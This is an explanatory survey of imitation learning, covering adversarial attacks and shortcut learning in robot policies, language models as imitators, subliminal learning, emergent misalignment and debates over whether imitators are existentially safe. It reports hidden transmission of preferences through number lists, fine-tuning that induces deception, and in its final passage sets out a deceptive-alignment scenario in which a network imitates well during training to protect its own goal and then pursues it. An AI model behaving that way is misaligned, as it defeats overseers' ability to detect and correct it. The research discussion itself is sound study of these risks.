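| Diffusion policy (refines random noise into actions) | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT (chooses from learned movements) | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

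Implicit cloning withstood the pattern when lifting the cube, but it rarely succeeded at the other two tasks even without it. Random patterns of the same strength had little effect on most policies. The diffusion policy, for example, still succeeded in at least 96% of runs on every task.

Some patterns also worked on policies they were not made for. On the can task, the pattern made for the diffusion policy cut plain cloning to 1% and VQ-BeT to 50%, compared with 72% and 93% under random patterns. But transfer was uneven, and the pattern made for plain cloning left the diffusion policy at 93% on the square nut.

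The cause may differ between tasks. In the cube task, the pattern that halved one diffusion policy's success was tested on separately trained diffusion policies, which still succeeded 97% of the time, so it probably depended on quirks of a single network. In the can task, the same test reduced success to zero. The policies may have learned the same fragile cues from the same demonstrations, but the shared weakness could also come from the image encoder, which has the same design in all five algorithms. Kalra and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right. Training new policies on the altered images could show whether the patterns contain useful features, but they did not do this.

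Larger policies are vulnerable too. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, using changes of at most 8 of 255 levels. The stronger of two attacks cut the success rate by 20 percentage points for closing a drawer and for moving one object near another, and by 45 points for opening a drawer. The weaker attack had little effect on the first two tasks. OpenVLA normally picked up a coke can only 10% of the time, and the stronger attack raised this by 33 points, apparently by disrupting a habitual mistake. A change in success rate is therefore a poor measure of vulnerability when a policy rarely succeeds.

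Defences can also carry over between tasks. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the changes that adversarial training had made to a policy's image encoder on some tasks and applied them to policies for other tasks. On a real robot arm with printed adversarial patches in view, average success rose from 20.3% to 45.8%. This suggests that part of the weakness lies in image features that many tasks share.

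### Policies that follow the scene or the camera

Robot policies also rely on cues that people can see. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies in a simulator to "put the spoon on the towel". All three reached for a coke can instead. They had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many datasets. The spoon task came from one of those datasets, and picking up the coke can came only from another.

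In a second example, the researchers fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on two small sets of recordings. One set, filmed from the left, showed someone putting a tissue bag on a plate. The other, filmed from the right, showed someone putting a snack bag on the plate. Both bags were on the table in every recording. When the robot was later told to put the snack bag on the plate but was given the image from the left camera, it put the tissue bag there instead.

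Xing and colleagues blame the way researchers assemble datasets of robot demonstrations. Each laboratory records a few tasks with its own robot, furniture and camera positions. Of about 182,000 tasks in Open X-Embodiment, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. A policy can therefore use the look of a scene to narrow down the task without processing the instruction.

### How much does the viewpoint reveal?

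Let u be the task and v the camera viewpoint. Suppose a collection has two sub-datasets of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that u and v are independent within each. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how uncertain a factor is, and mutual information, I, measures how much one factor reveals about another. Xing and colleagues' result follows in four steps:

1. Identifying the task takes one bit to specify the sub-dataset, plus the average uncertainty within it, so H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2.
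2. For the same reason, H(v) = 1 + [H(v₁) + H(v₂)]/2.
3. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from but nothing more about the task, so I(u, v) = 1 bit.
4. Normalised mutual information is 2 × I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, this equals 2/(2 + C/2), or 4/(C + 4).

If each sub-dataset has k equally likely tasks and k equally likely viewpoints, each of the four entropies is log₂ k:

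| k | C | Mutual information | Normalised | Added by the instruction once the viewpoint is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 4 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 8 bits | 1 bit | 1/3 | 2 bits |
| 16 | 16 bits | 1 bit | 1/5 | 4 bits |

The mutual information stays at 1 bit because the viewpoint always rules out half the tasks. The normalised value falls only because there is more total variation to divide by, but Xing and colleagues interpret the fall as a weaker spurious correlation.

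The last column better shows why variety helps. It follows *PerturBot*, which defines a shortcut by how little the task-relevant evidence adds once the cue is known. With one task per sub-dataset, the instruction adds nothing once the viewpoint is known, so a policy can ignore it without increasing its training loss. With four tasks, a policy that used only the viewpoint would choose the right one a quarter of the time.

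Adding viewpoints without adding tasks also lowers the normalised value, but the instruction still adds nothing. The extra viewpoints may still help because the policy has to learn which of many viewpoints go with each task, and networks tend to favour simple cues.

Reducing the mutual information itself requires the sub-datasets to overlap. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the normalised mutual information that reaches zero when all tasks and viewpoints appear in both sub-datasets, but their proof holds only if each shared value is equally common in both. Suppose 99% of the recordings in one sub-dataset show task A and 99% use the left camera, while in the other both figures are 1%. The bound is zero, but the viewpoint still provides 0.86 bits of information about the task.

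### Breaking the link between viewpoint and task

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on ten tasks in the simulated benchmark LIBERO, in which a robot moves a bowl from different places to a plate. They paired one set of bowl positions with one range of camera angles and another set with a second range, then swapped the pairings for testing. The policies were a diffusion policy without language input, a small vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and π0.

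When the training data had too little variety, the policies never succeeded on the swapped pairings and instead carried out the tasks that matched the viewpoint. Widening each range of angles or bringing the two ranges closer together reduced this behaviour in all three policies. Increasing the number of bowl positions per sub-dataset from one to five helped the two policies that received instructions, but not the diffusion policy. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the requested task.

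The distance between the two groups of viewpoints matters partly because it affects the first steps of training. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, tripling that distance roughly triples the first update to the viewpoint's weight. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, which may be why policies rely on the images.

More variety in viewpoints can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, the viewpoint identified the task exactly, and MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. Assuming that five tasks had shared each of the original viewpoints, the mutual information between viewpoint and task rose from 1 bit to 3.3, and its normalised value rose from 0.46 to 1.

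On the real robot, the researchers tried two ways of repairing the data for the two bags. They either added recordings of a third object from both cameras or used an image generator to show each recording from the other camera's position. People watched videos of the tests and scored each run from 0 (no sign of the shortcut) to 1 (a clear case of it).

| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
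|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object removed the shortcut even though the original two tasks still had separate cameras. If it made up half the recordings from each camera, the mutual information between viewpoint and task would fall only to 0.5 bits. But each viewpoint would now go with two equally common tasks, so the instruction would add 1 bit of information about the task, up from none. The experiments had only ten trials per condition, and the researchers did not identify which cues policies use after training on all of Open X-Embodiment.

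### LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven parts of the LIBERO tasks and tested ten models. The table shows success rates for four of them:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
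| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

Some of these changes are large, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance from the scene. A person controlling the robot would still recognise the objects, but a policy that has learned to associate positions in the image with movements may miss them.

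A policy can score highly without using the right information. OpenVLA-OFT performed well with reworded instructions, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it usually carried out the original task. Several models also performed well when objects were added to the scene but failed when the target was moved, which suggests they had memorised its position.

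In Zhang and colleagues' tests with swapped objects, robot arms returned to the old places. The researchers also requested a different object without changing the scene. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models ignored the new instruction and went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0, its variant π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training. These three used the instruction, but mainly to select a memorized location.

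Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, compared with 85.7% for π0.5, though changes in viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. But in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rates of seven policies fell from 79–97% in ordinary conditions to 40–63% under a wider set of disturbances. On average, the policies kept only about a third of their ordinary success rate when something blocked part of the view, and about half when their actions were delayed. One policy that did slightly worse than another in ordinary conditions (94% against 95%) did better under the disturbances (58% against 50%).

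### Remedies from 2026

Models trained on the same recordings can differ in whether they learn a shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* repeated the two-viewpoint experiment with several vision-language-action models. On swapped pairings, π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint 99% of the time, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it completed only 10% of the requested tasks.

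The paper's remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that learns to identify the task from the policy's image features, while training adjusts those features to make the classifier fail. The visual signs of the task keep changing, so the instruction becomes a more reliable cue.

| Model | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut rate | Success, training pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
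| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The averages for π0.5 combine two training runs in which the method worked and one that kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. In a real-robot test, cup colour and a background towel both matched the task during training. Scrubbing raised one SmolVLA variant's score on swapped pairings from 0% to 100%.

Task scrubbing needs a task label for every recording, and the researchers tested it only with pairs of tasks. They also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by measuring success on the swapped pairings. Engineers could not run that test for a shortcut they did not yet know about.

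*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first trains an encoder on clips with altered viewpoint, background, camera settings and image quality. The encoder learns one set of features that stays the same when the appearance changes and another that captures the appearance. The policy then learns to predict the stable features of the next few frames and uses that prediction to choose its actions.

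In the two-viewpoint test, this raised success from 0% to 58% and cut the shortcut score from 0.73 to 0.05. Predicting ordinary features of the future, which still included appearance, left success at 0%. On the four visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, the method averaged 69.1%, while an ordinary policy given the same altered clips averaged 38.2%, so the altered clips alone did not account for the improvement. The two did about equally well on the original tasks.

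The method did worse on the original tasks, with a success rate of 81.6% compared with 95.3% for OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, which also did better under changes in lighting and background. Kim and colleagues point out that a background can be irrelevant in one task and informative in another, so removing it from the features may discard information the task requires. Their method also doesn't address shortcuts based on the wording of instructions or the demonstrators' habits.

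*PerturBot* changes the training data instead, adding distracting objects to wrist-camera images, writing more detailed instructions, and including random movements and failed attempts labelled with what the robot actually did. With all three changes, π0.5 succeeded in 84% of 50 real pick-and-place tests, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. The success rate was only 44% when noise was added to the inputs or some of them were dropped. In separate tests, objects near the wrist camera diverted the arm in 20% of trials, down from 68%.

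When an object is moved, π0.5's attention from the object's name follows it to its new place, even when the arm goes to the old one. Zhang and colleagues reduced these errors without retraining the model. At each step of generating a movement, their method strengthens the instruction's influence through the image and removes its direct influence on the action. When objects had moved, the arm reached the right one in 52.6% of attempts, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

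### When does more data help?

More data helps when it varies something that previously stayed fixed. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Lin and others, based on more than 40,000 human demonstrations. Performance levelled off after about 50 demonstrations for each environment-object pair. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments.

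*Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) found a similar pattern in a cup-stacking task. Adding demonstrations in a fixed set of simulated worlds eventually stopped helping, but spreading 1,000 demonstrations over more worlds, from 10 up to 1,000, kept improving success in unseen scenes.

Training data has to vary in the same ways as the conditions the robot will face. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training with one object in more scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on which of two training methods was used. With unseen objects, both methods initially did worse than the starting policy, and only one recovered as scenes were added. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied episodes and raised its overall LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a changed camera viewpoint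 rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Synthetic recordings can add variety that real demonstrations lack. Tong and colleagues used a video generator to change the backgrounds and lighting in real demonstrations. Training on a suitable mixture of real and synthetic recordings improved success in unfamiliar conditions by more than 54%, but too large a share of synthetic recordings made training less stable.

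Changing the appearance of a recording can't add an action that nobody demonstrated. *PerturBot* gives the example of a gripper that closes on nothing and lifts anyway, because in successful demonstrations lifting always follows closing. To teach the robot to reopen its gripper and try again, somebody has to record that correction.

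## Language models as imitators of people

Training a robot policy requires recording people doing the task. Language models learn from books, articles, web pages and code, a far larger record that people made for other reasons. Developers split this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, training raises the probability that the model gives to the token the writer put next.

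This is behaviour cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the writer is the demonstrator. For a text of tokens x₀, x₁, …, x_M, the loss has the same form as it does for a driving policy:

L(θ) = −(1/M) × [ln π(x₁ | x₀) + ln π(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + … + ln π(x_M | x₀, …, x_{M−1})]

A program generates text by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The model continues text that it partly wrote, so errors can compound. It may also treat its own guesses as evidence, as the imitator with the slot machines did.

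### What the text leaves out

Someone who tosses a coin and writes "The coin landed on" already knows the next word. A model that receives only those words can do no better than give heads and tails 50% each, however much text it has learned from. The model's unavoidable disadvantage, in bits, is

H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | text so far, what the writer knew)

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for robot tasks. For the coin, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. When the model generates the sentence itself, it names a side, as human writers do, although nobody has tossed a coin. Invented references may arise in a similar way, since people who begin a citation usually have the source in front of them.

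The text may not show who is writing. Suppose 80% of the people who write a certain kind of web page know the answer to a question and 20% share a common misconception. The best imitator matches them as a group by giving the wrong answer 20% of the time, even though each person would answer the same way every time.

### Why assistants are not pure imitators

An assistant is a pretrained model that its developer has trained further. Part of this training is still behaviour cloning, on example conversations with good replies. Other methods have no demonstrator. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning can reward code that passes its tests, whether or not a person would have written it that way.

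The demonstrators are now often other language models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models write training examples for other models, filter the text used in pretraining, label preferences and judge outputs. An assistant's reply is therefore not an estimate of what a person would write. If it differs from a human reply, the cause may be poor imitation or later training that worked as intended.

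### Centaur

Some researchers train language models specifically to predict people's decisions. The best-known of these models is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and others introduced in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments in areas such as memory, learning and gambling. They wrote out each participant's whole session in words and trained the model to predict the participant's responses.

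Centaur outperformed existing psychological models at predicting the choices of participants it had not been trained on. New participants in a familiar experiment are still close to the training distribution, so the researchers also tested Centaur on experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or a new subject. Its predictions generalised to these as well.

Centaur could predict people's choices without processing the task as they do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, examined the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may earn a reward. They described the task's structure to other language models but did not train them on it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A good fit on this task therefore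 doesn't require Centaur's training, and it is weak evidence that a model reaches its answers as people do.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) adds that Centaur's task in every experiment is to continue a story about another agent. A participant at a slot machine tries to win money, while Centaur predicts which button the participant in the transcript will press.

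This difference could matter outside the training data. A transcript contains the participant's earlier choices, so a model could repeat those, like a copycat policy, without using the instructions. Researchers could check for this by rewriting the instructions so that a person would choose differently, while keeping the earlier choices the same. Moving the requested object served the same purpose in the tests of robot arms.

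### Simulated survey respondents

Real respondents cost money, so pollsters and market researchers have a practical reason to want imitations of them. They give a model a description of a person, such as age, sex and party, and ask it to answer as that person would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and others, who reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys this way. Later studies it reviews found that simulated answers could misrepresent the variation within a population, and that they changed with the order and labelling of the options.

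New questions are a better test than familiar ones, because the results of old polls may be in the model's training data. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested popular industry approaches in four experiments. A simulator called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points, and bigger models and more data did not help.

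The polling firm Verasight, which published that report, also asked other researchers to submit questions in December 2025. It put the questions to 2,000 US adults and had a language model simulate each person's answers from their demographic traits. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the simulated answers did not reproduce the human pattern on either political or non-political questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

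Pew Research Center, which also surveys real people, reports from its own experiments and others' that simulated answers stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. A model can understate disagreement even when it predicts individuals well. If 60% of a group support a policy, a model that always gives the most likely answer predicts 60% of the members correctly, which is more than it would by guessing in proportion, but its simulated group supports the policy unanimously. If the model had accurate probabilities, drawing answers from them would restore the 60–40 split.

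### Cloned web agents

Language models can also imitate actions, such as clicking and typing in a browser. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small models to copy how GPT-5.5, a much larger model, carried out tasks on websites. The benchmark recreates sites in the styles of different eras of the internet. They trained the small models on one version and tested them on that version and five others. The table shows success rates for Qwen 3.5 4B.

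| Training | Version seen in training | Five unseen versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.0–1.6% |
| Cloning the actions only | 9.7% | 5.2–10.7% |
| Cloning the actions and written reasoning | 29.8% | 26.2–28.5% |
| Cloning, then corrections of its own failures | 41.1% | 35.3–38.8% |
| GPT-5.5 itself | 70.9% | 68.0–71.8% |

The cloned agent scored only about two points lower on average when the page design was new, which is within the margin of error. Most of the gap between the agent and GPT-5.5 was already present with the familiar design.

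Part of the gap came from reasons that the actions alone don't show. The agent works from the current page and its own earlier responses, so it keeps a plan or a note about a confirmation code only if it writes it down. Training the agent to imitate only the clicks left out these written plans and notes, and its success rate was a third as high. This resembles the experiment in which people told a robot why they were reaching for a cup.

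Another part came from mistakes that GPT-5.5 had not made in its recordings. For the fourth row of the table, GPT-5.5 found the first wrong step in each failed attempt and rewrote the agent's responses from that step on, based on the pages the agent had reached. This is close to DAgger, except that GPT-5.5 also corrected the reasoning and imitated the agent's writing style. The largest gains came from checking steps and answers and from getting out of loops. More rounds of plain cloning did not have the same effect.

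Every method succeeded less than 8% of the time on live websites. Those tasks differ from the benchmark tasks in more than appearance, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar pages alone.

### Subliminal learning

A student model that copies another model can pick up more than the behaviour its developers wanted. Alex Cloud and others described an extreme case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. The experiment has four steps:

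1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on these lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Feng and colleagues ran this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 25,800 number lists. A student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights could change, and 87% of the time when it was trained with a rank-1 adapter. An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable change to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-1 change has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the full matrix.

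Surprisingly, the more restricted student picked up more of the teacher's preference for cats. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent when all the weights could change, so they attributed it to adapters. Feng and colleagues found that the peak disappeared once they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. With 500,000 number lists, even the student with no restrictions acquired the preference strongly, but repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists, while a restricted student, or one with too many lists to memorise, has to find a simple change that explains them all. Loving cats is apparently such a change for a model that shares the teacher's weights.

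### How numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that explains why shared weights help. The core of it takes a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which includes the preference. For any one input, let J be the matrix that records how much each output moves when each weight moves. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

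η × JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and Δ is η × |JΔ|², which is never negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer JΔ and the argument fails.

In the cat experiment, the teacher has an instruction instead of changed weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) showed that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, calculated as the average difference between activations with and without the instruction. Removing this vector while the teacher generated its numbers removed nearly all of the effect on the student. The student learned a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the acquired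 preference. For four animals, adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal, and students did not learn those preferences from the numbers.

Shared initial weights make transfer much stronger, but they are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students under varied settings and counted how often one gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. These are their results for small models called Pythia:

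| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rates were far above chance. In a second family of models, OLMo, sharing only the initial weights was no better than sharing neither the initial weights nor the pretraining text.

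Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, but in OLMo only 5% to 36%. Some of the signal can therefore lie in how often each number appears, though a person who noticed these frequencies would have no reason to connect them with cats.

People could not see the useful signal in the relabelled-image experiments either, but that signal also occurs in real photographs, so networks of other designs could learn from it. The link between cats and particular numbers exists mainly inside the teacher model rather than in the world, so it is more like the interference between stored features. This may be why the link transfers best to a copy of the same model.

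The acquired preference can also depend on the wording around a question. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under the same instruction, but only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. A test that used only the Qwen instruction would have missed the change.

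### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and other narrow datasets can cause it too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

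Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect across eight models and 13 training datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

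so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers had caused the shift.

The extreme scores may be misleading. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for some of its bad answers. The adapters changed fewer parts of Qwen3.8-27B than of the other models because of its unusual design, so its score may not reflect greater resistance. Results also depended on the test. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but it raised discrimination by 0.18 on the fuller test.

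The same thing can happen with harmless demonstrations. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) recounts another experiment by Betley's group, in which GPT-4.1 was trained on archaic bird names and began to respond more generally as if it were living in the 19th century. At least two rules fit those examples: using old names for birds, or writing like a person from that time. The effect was much weaker in one open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B, so models can generalise differently from the same demonstrations.

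One explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning changes which kind it imitates. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is continuing the work of a well-meaning programmer rather than a malicious one, and that each example of insecure code is ten times as likely to come from the malicious one. After three examples, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the malicious programmer, whose answers to other questions would also be harmful. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation. Domingues and colleagues list rival explanations based on the intent that the data implies or on the training process, and say that no study has yet tested them against one another on the same models and data.

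What a model learned before narrow fine-tuning seems to influence how it behaves afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the activations each question produced before the fine-tuning to partly predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards.

Superficial cues also affect how models behave. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on differences in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

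Engineers can sometimes make a model learn only the narrow rule. Anna Soligo and others, cited by Feng and colleagues, did this by adding a KL-divergence penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. But when Feng and colleagues trained student models on pairs of replies selected to carry a hidden preference for owls, a stronger penalty of the same kind made the students mention owls more.

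## Would an imitator of humans stay safe in new situations?

Some AI safety researchers hope that imitation could produce very capable systems that would not threaten humanity. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue for this as follows:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of leaving everyone else defenceless.
2. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
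3. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. It will therefore probably not take control and allow extinction.

The conclusion covers only extinction. People commit fraud and start wars, so a faithful imitator might do the same. The conclusion also doesn't cover imitators that developers later train for reward, which Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) discuss in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

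Cohen and Hutter think agents trained to be as competent as possible are a serious threat, and they want regulators to treat imitators differently. Since training pushes an imitator towards a safe target, they think anyone who predicts disaster should have to justify every step. They respond to six arguments that imitators would lead to disaster.

### Unwilling or unable?

When Grilo (2024) shared *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett objected to the first step of the paper's argument. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. The historical record fits both unwillingness and inability, just as Pomerleau's recordings fitted both a rule based on the road and one based on the grass.

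Grilo replied that most people eventually stop wanting more, and that someone with $10 million has little reason to take large risks to reach $10 trillion. He added that people tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would already be behaving unlike them. Barnett answered that people gain power slowly because they can't do it faster. He said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could, but neither he nor Grilo had data on this.

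Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubts that imitation will make them very powerful. This is a weaker kind of safety, because a system could make each decision as a person would and still run faster than a person and in thousands of copies, which would give it options that no individual has had. Grilo expects many imitators to exist and to limit one another's power. That would help less if most were copies of the same model, since they would tend to make the same choices.

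### Krueger's argument about planning

David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that an imitator could become dangerous by learning how people plan. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, when trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them. That process involves planning.
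2. The model probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore plan in a way that doesn't fit human aims. Such a planner would probably seek things that help with almost any goal, such as money or influence, and this could make it dangerous.

In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead or wants only a limited amount of something, and the model learns to plan without that limit.

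Suppose a person considers only the next ten years. They can do a job now, which is worth 10 units, or spend 20 years trying to gain control of the world's resources and then do the job on a scale worth 1,000 units. The ten-year planner gives the second plan no value because the benefit comes too late. A planner with no time limit multiplies 1,000 by the chance of success:

| Chance of gaining control | Value of the job now | Value of seeking control, with no time limit | Ten-year planner | Planner with no time limit |
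|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.001 | does the job | does the job |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 100 | does the job | seeks control |

Nearly everyone whose decisions appear in the training data is in the first row, where the two planners agree, but an advanced AI system might be in the second row.

Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever planned in this unlimited way in any context, so the data would rule it out. Even thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to be sure of succeeding.

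The reply is strong when the data contains choices on which the planners differ. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 20 fewer bits to describe, so the odds start at about a million to one in its favour. If the human planner gives each recorded choice a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited one gives it 0.45, every choice halves those odds. The odds are even after 20 choices, and after 40 they are about a million to one in favour of the human planner. But a choice to which both planners give the same probability leaves the odds unchanged.

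Some records do show how far ahead people plan. People save too little for retirement and put off going to the doctor, which a planner that looked ahead without limit would not do. Human data would rule out a planner that never rests even more easily. The hardest case for Cohen and Hutter is a model that has learned ordinary human habits, including laziness, but has no limit on what it would do with an opportunity that no person in the data ever had.

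They argue that such a model would be cumbersome because it would need one rule for most contexts and another for a few special ones. This is a good reason to doubt a model that switches planners without cause. In the table, though, a single rule produces both rows, and the ten-year planner needs the extra condition.

They also consider whether a network might settle on a planner that is close to the human one but slightly wrong. They argue that an advanced algorithm would make the small correction, because training selects explanations by how well they fit the data. But as with spurious correlations, the correction can take a long time, and if the two planners agree on all the data, making it does not reduce the loss.

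Krueger notes that mistakes in imitating people may be relatively harmless, and that engineers could restrict the model to rule out solutions that involve planning. He doesn't claim that disaster is likely, but he points out that if a person knows things the model doesn't, the model's solution could look very different from the person's.

### Deceptive alignment

Krueger's planner is a bad copy of a human one. Deceptive alignment concerns a planner that imitates people well on purpose, while it has a different goal. Evan Hubinger and others described the idea in 2019, mainly for reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitators:

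1. Training produces a network that contains a planning subroutine with its own goal.
2. The subroutine represents the facts that it is part of a program on Earth, that training will change the program if it imitates badly, and that its outputs will later affect the world.
3. It therefore produces accurate imitations during training, so that its goal survives.
4. After training, it uses its outputs to pursue the goal.

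On the training data, such a network would have the same loss as an honest imitator.

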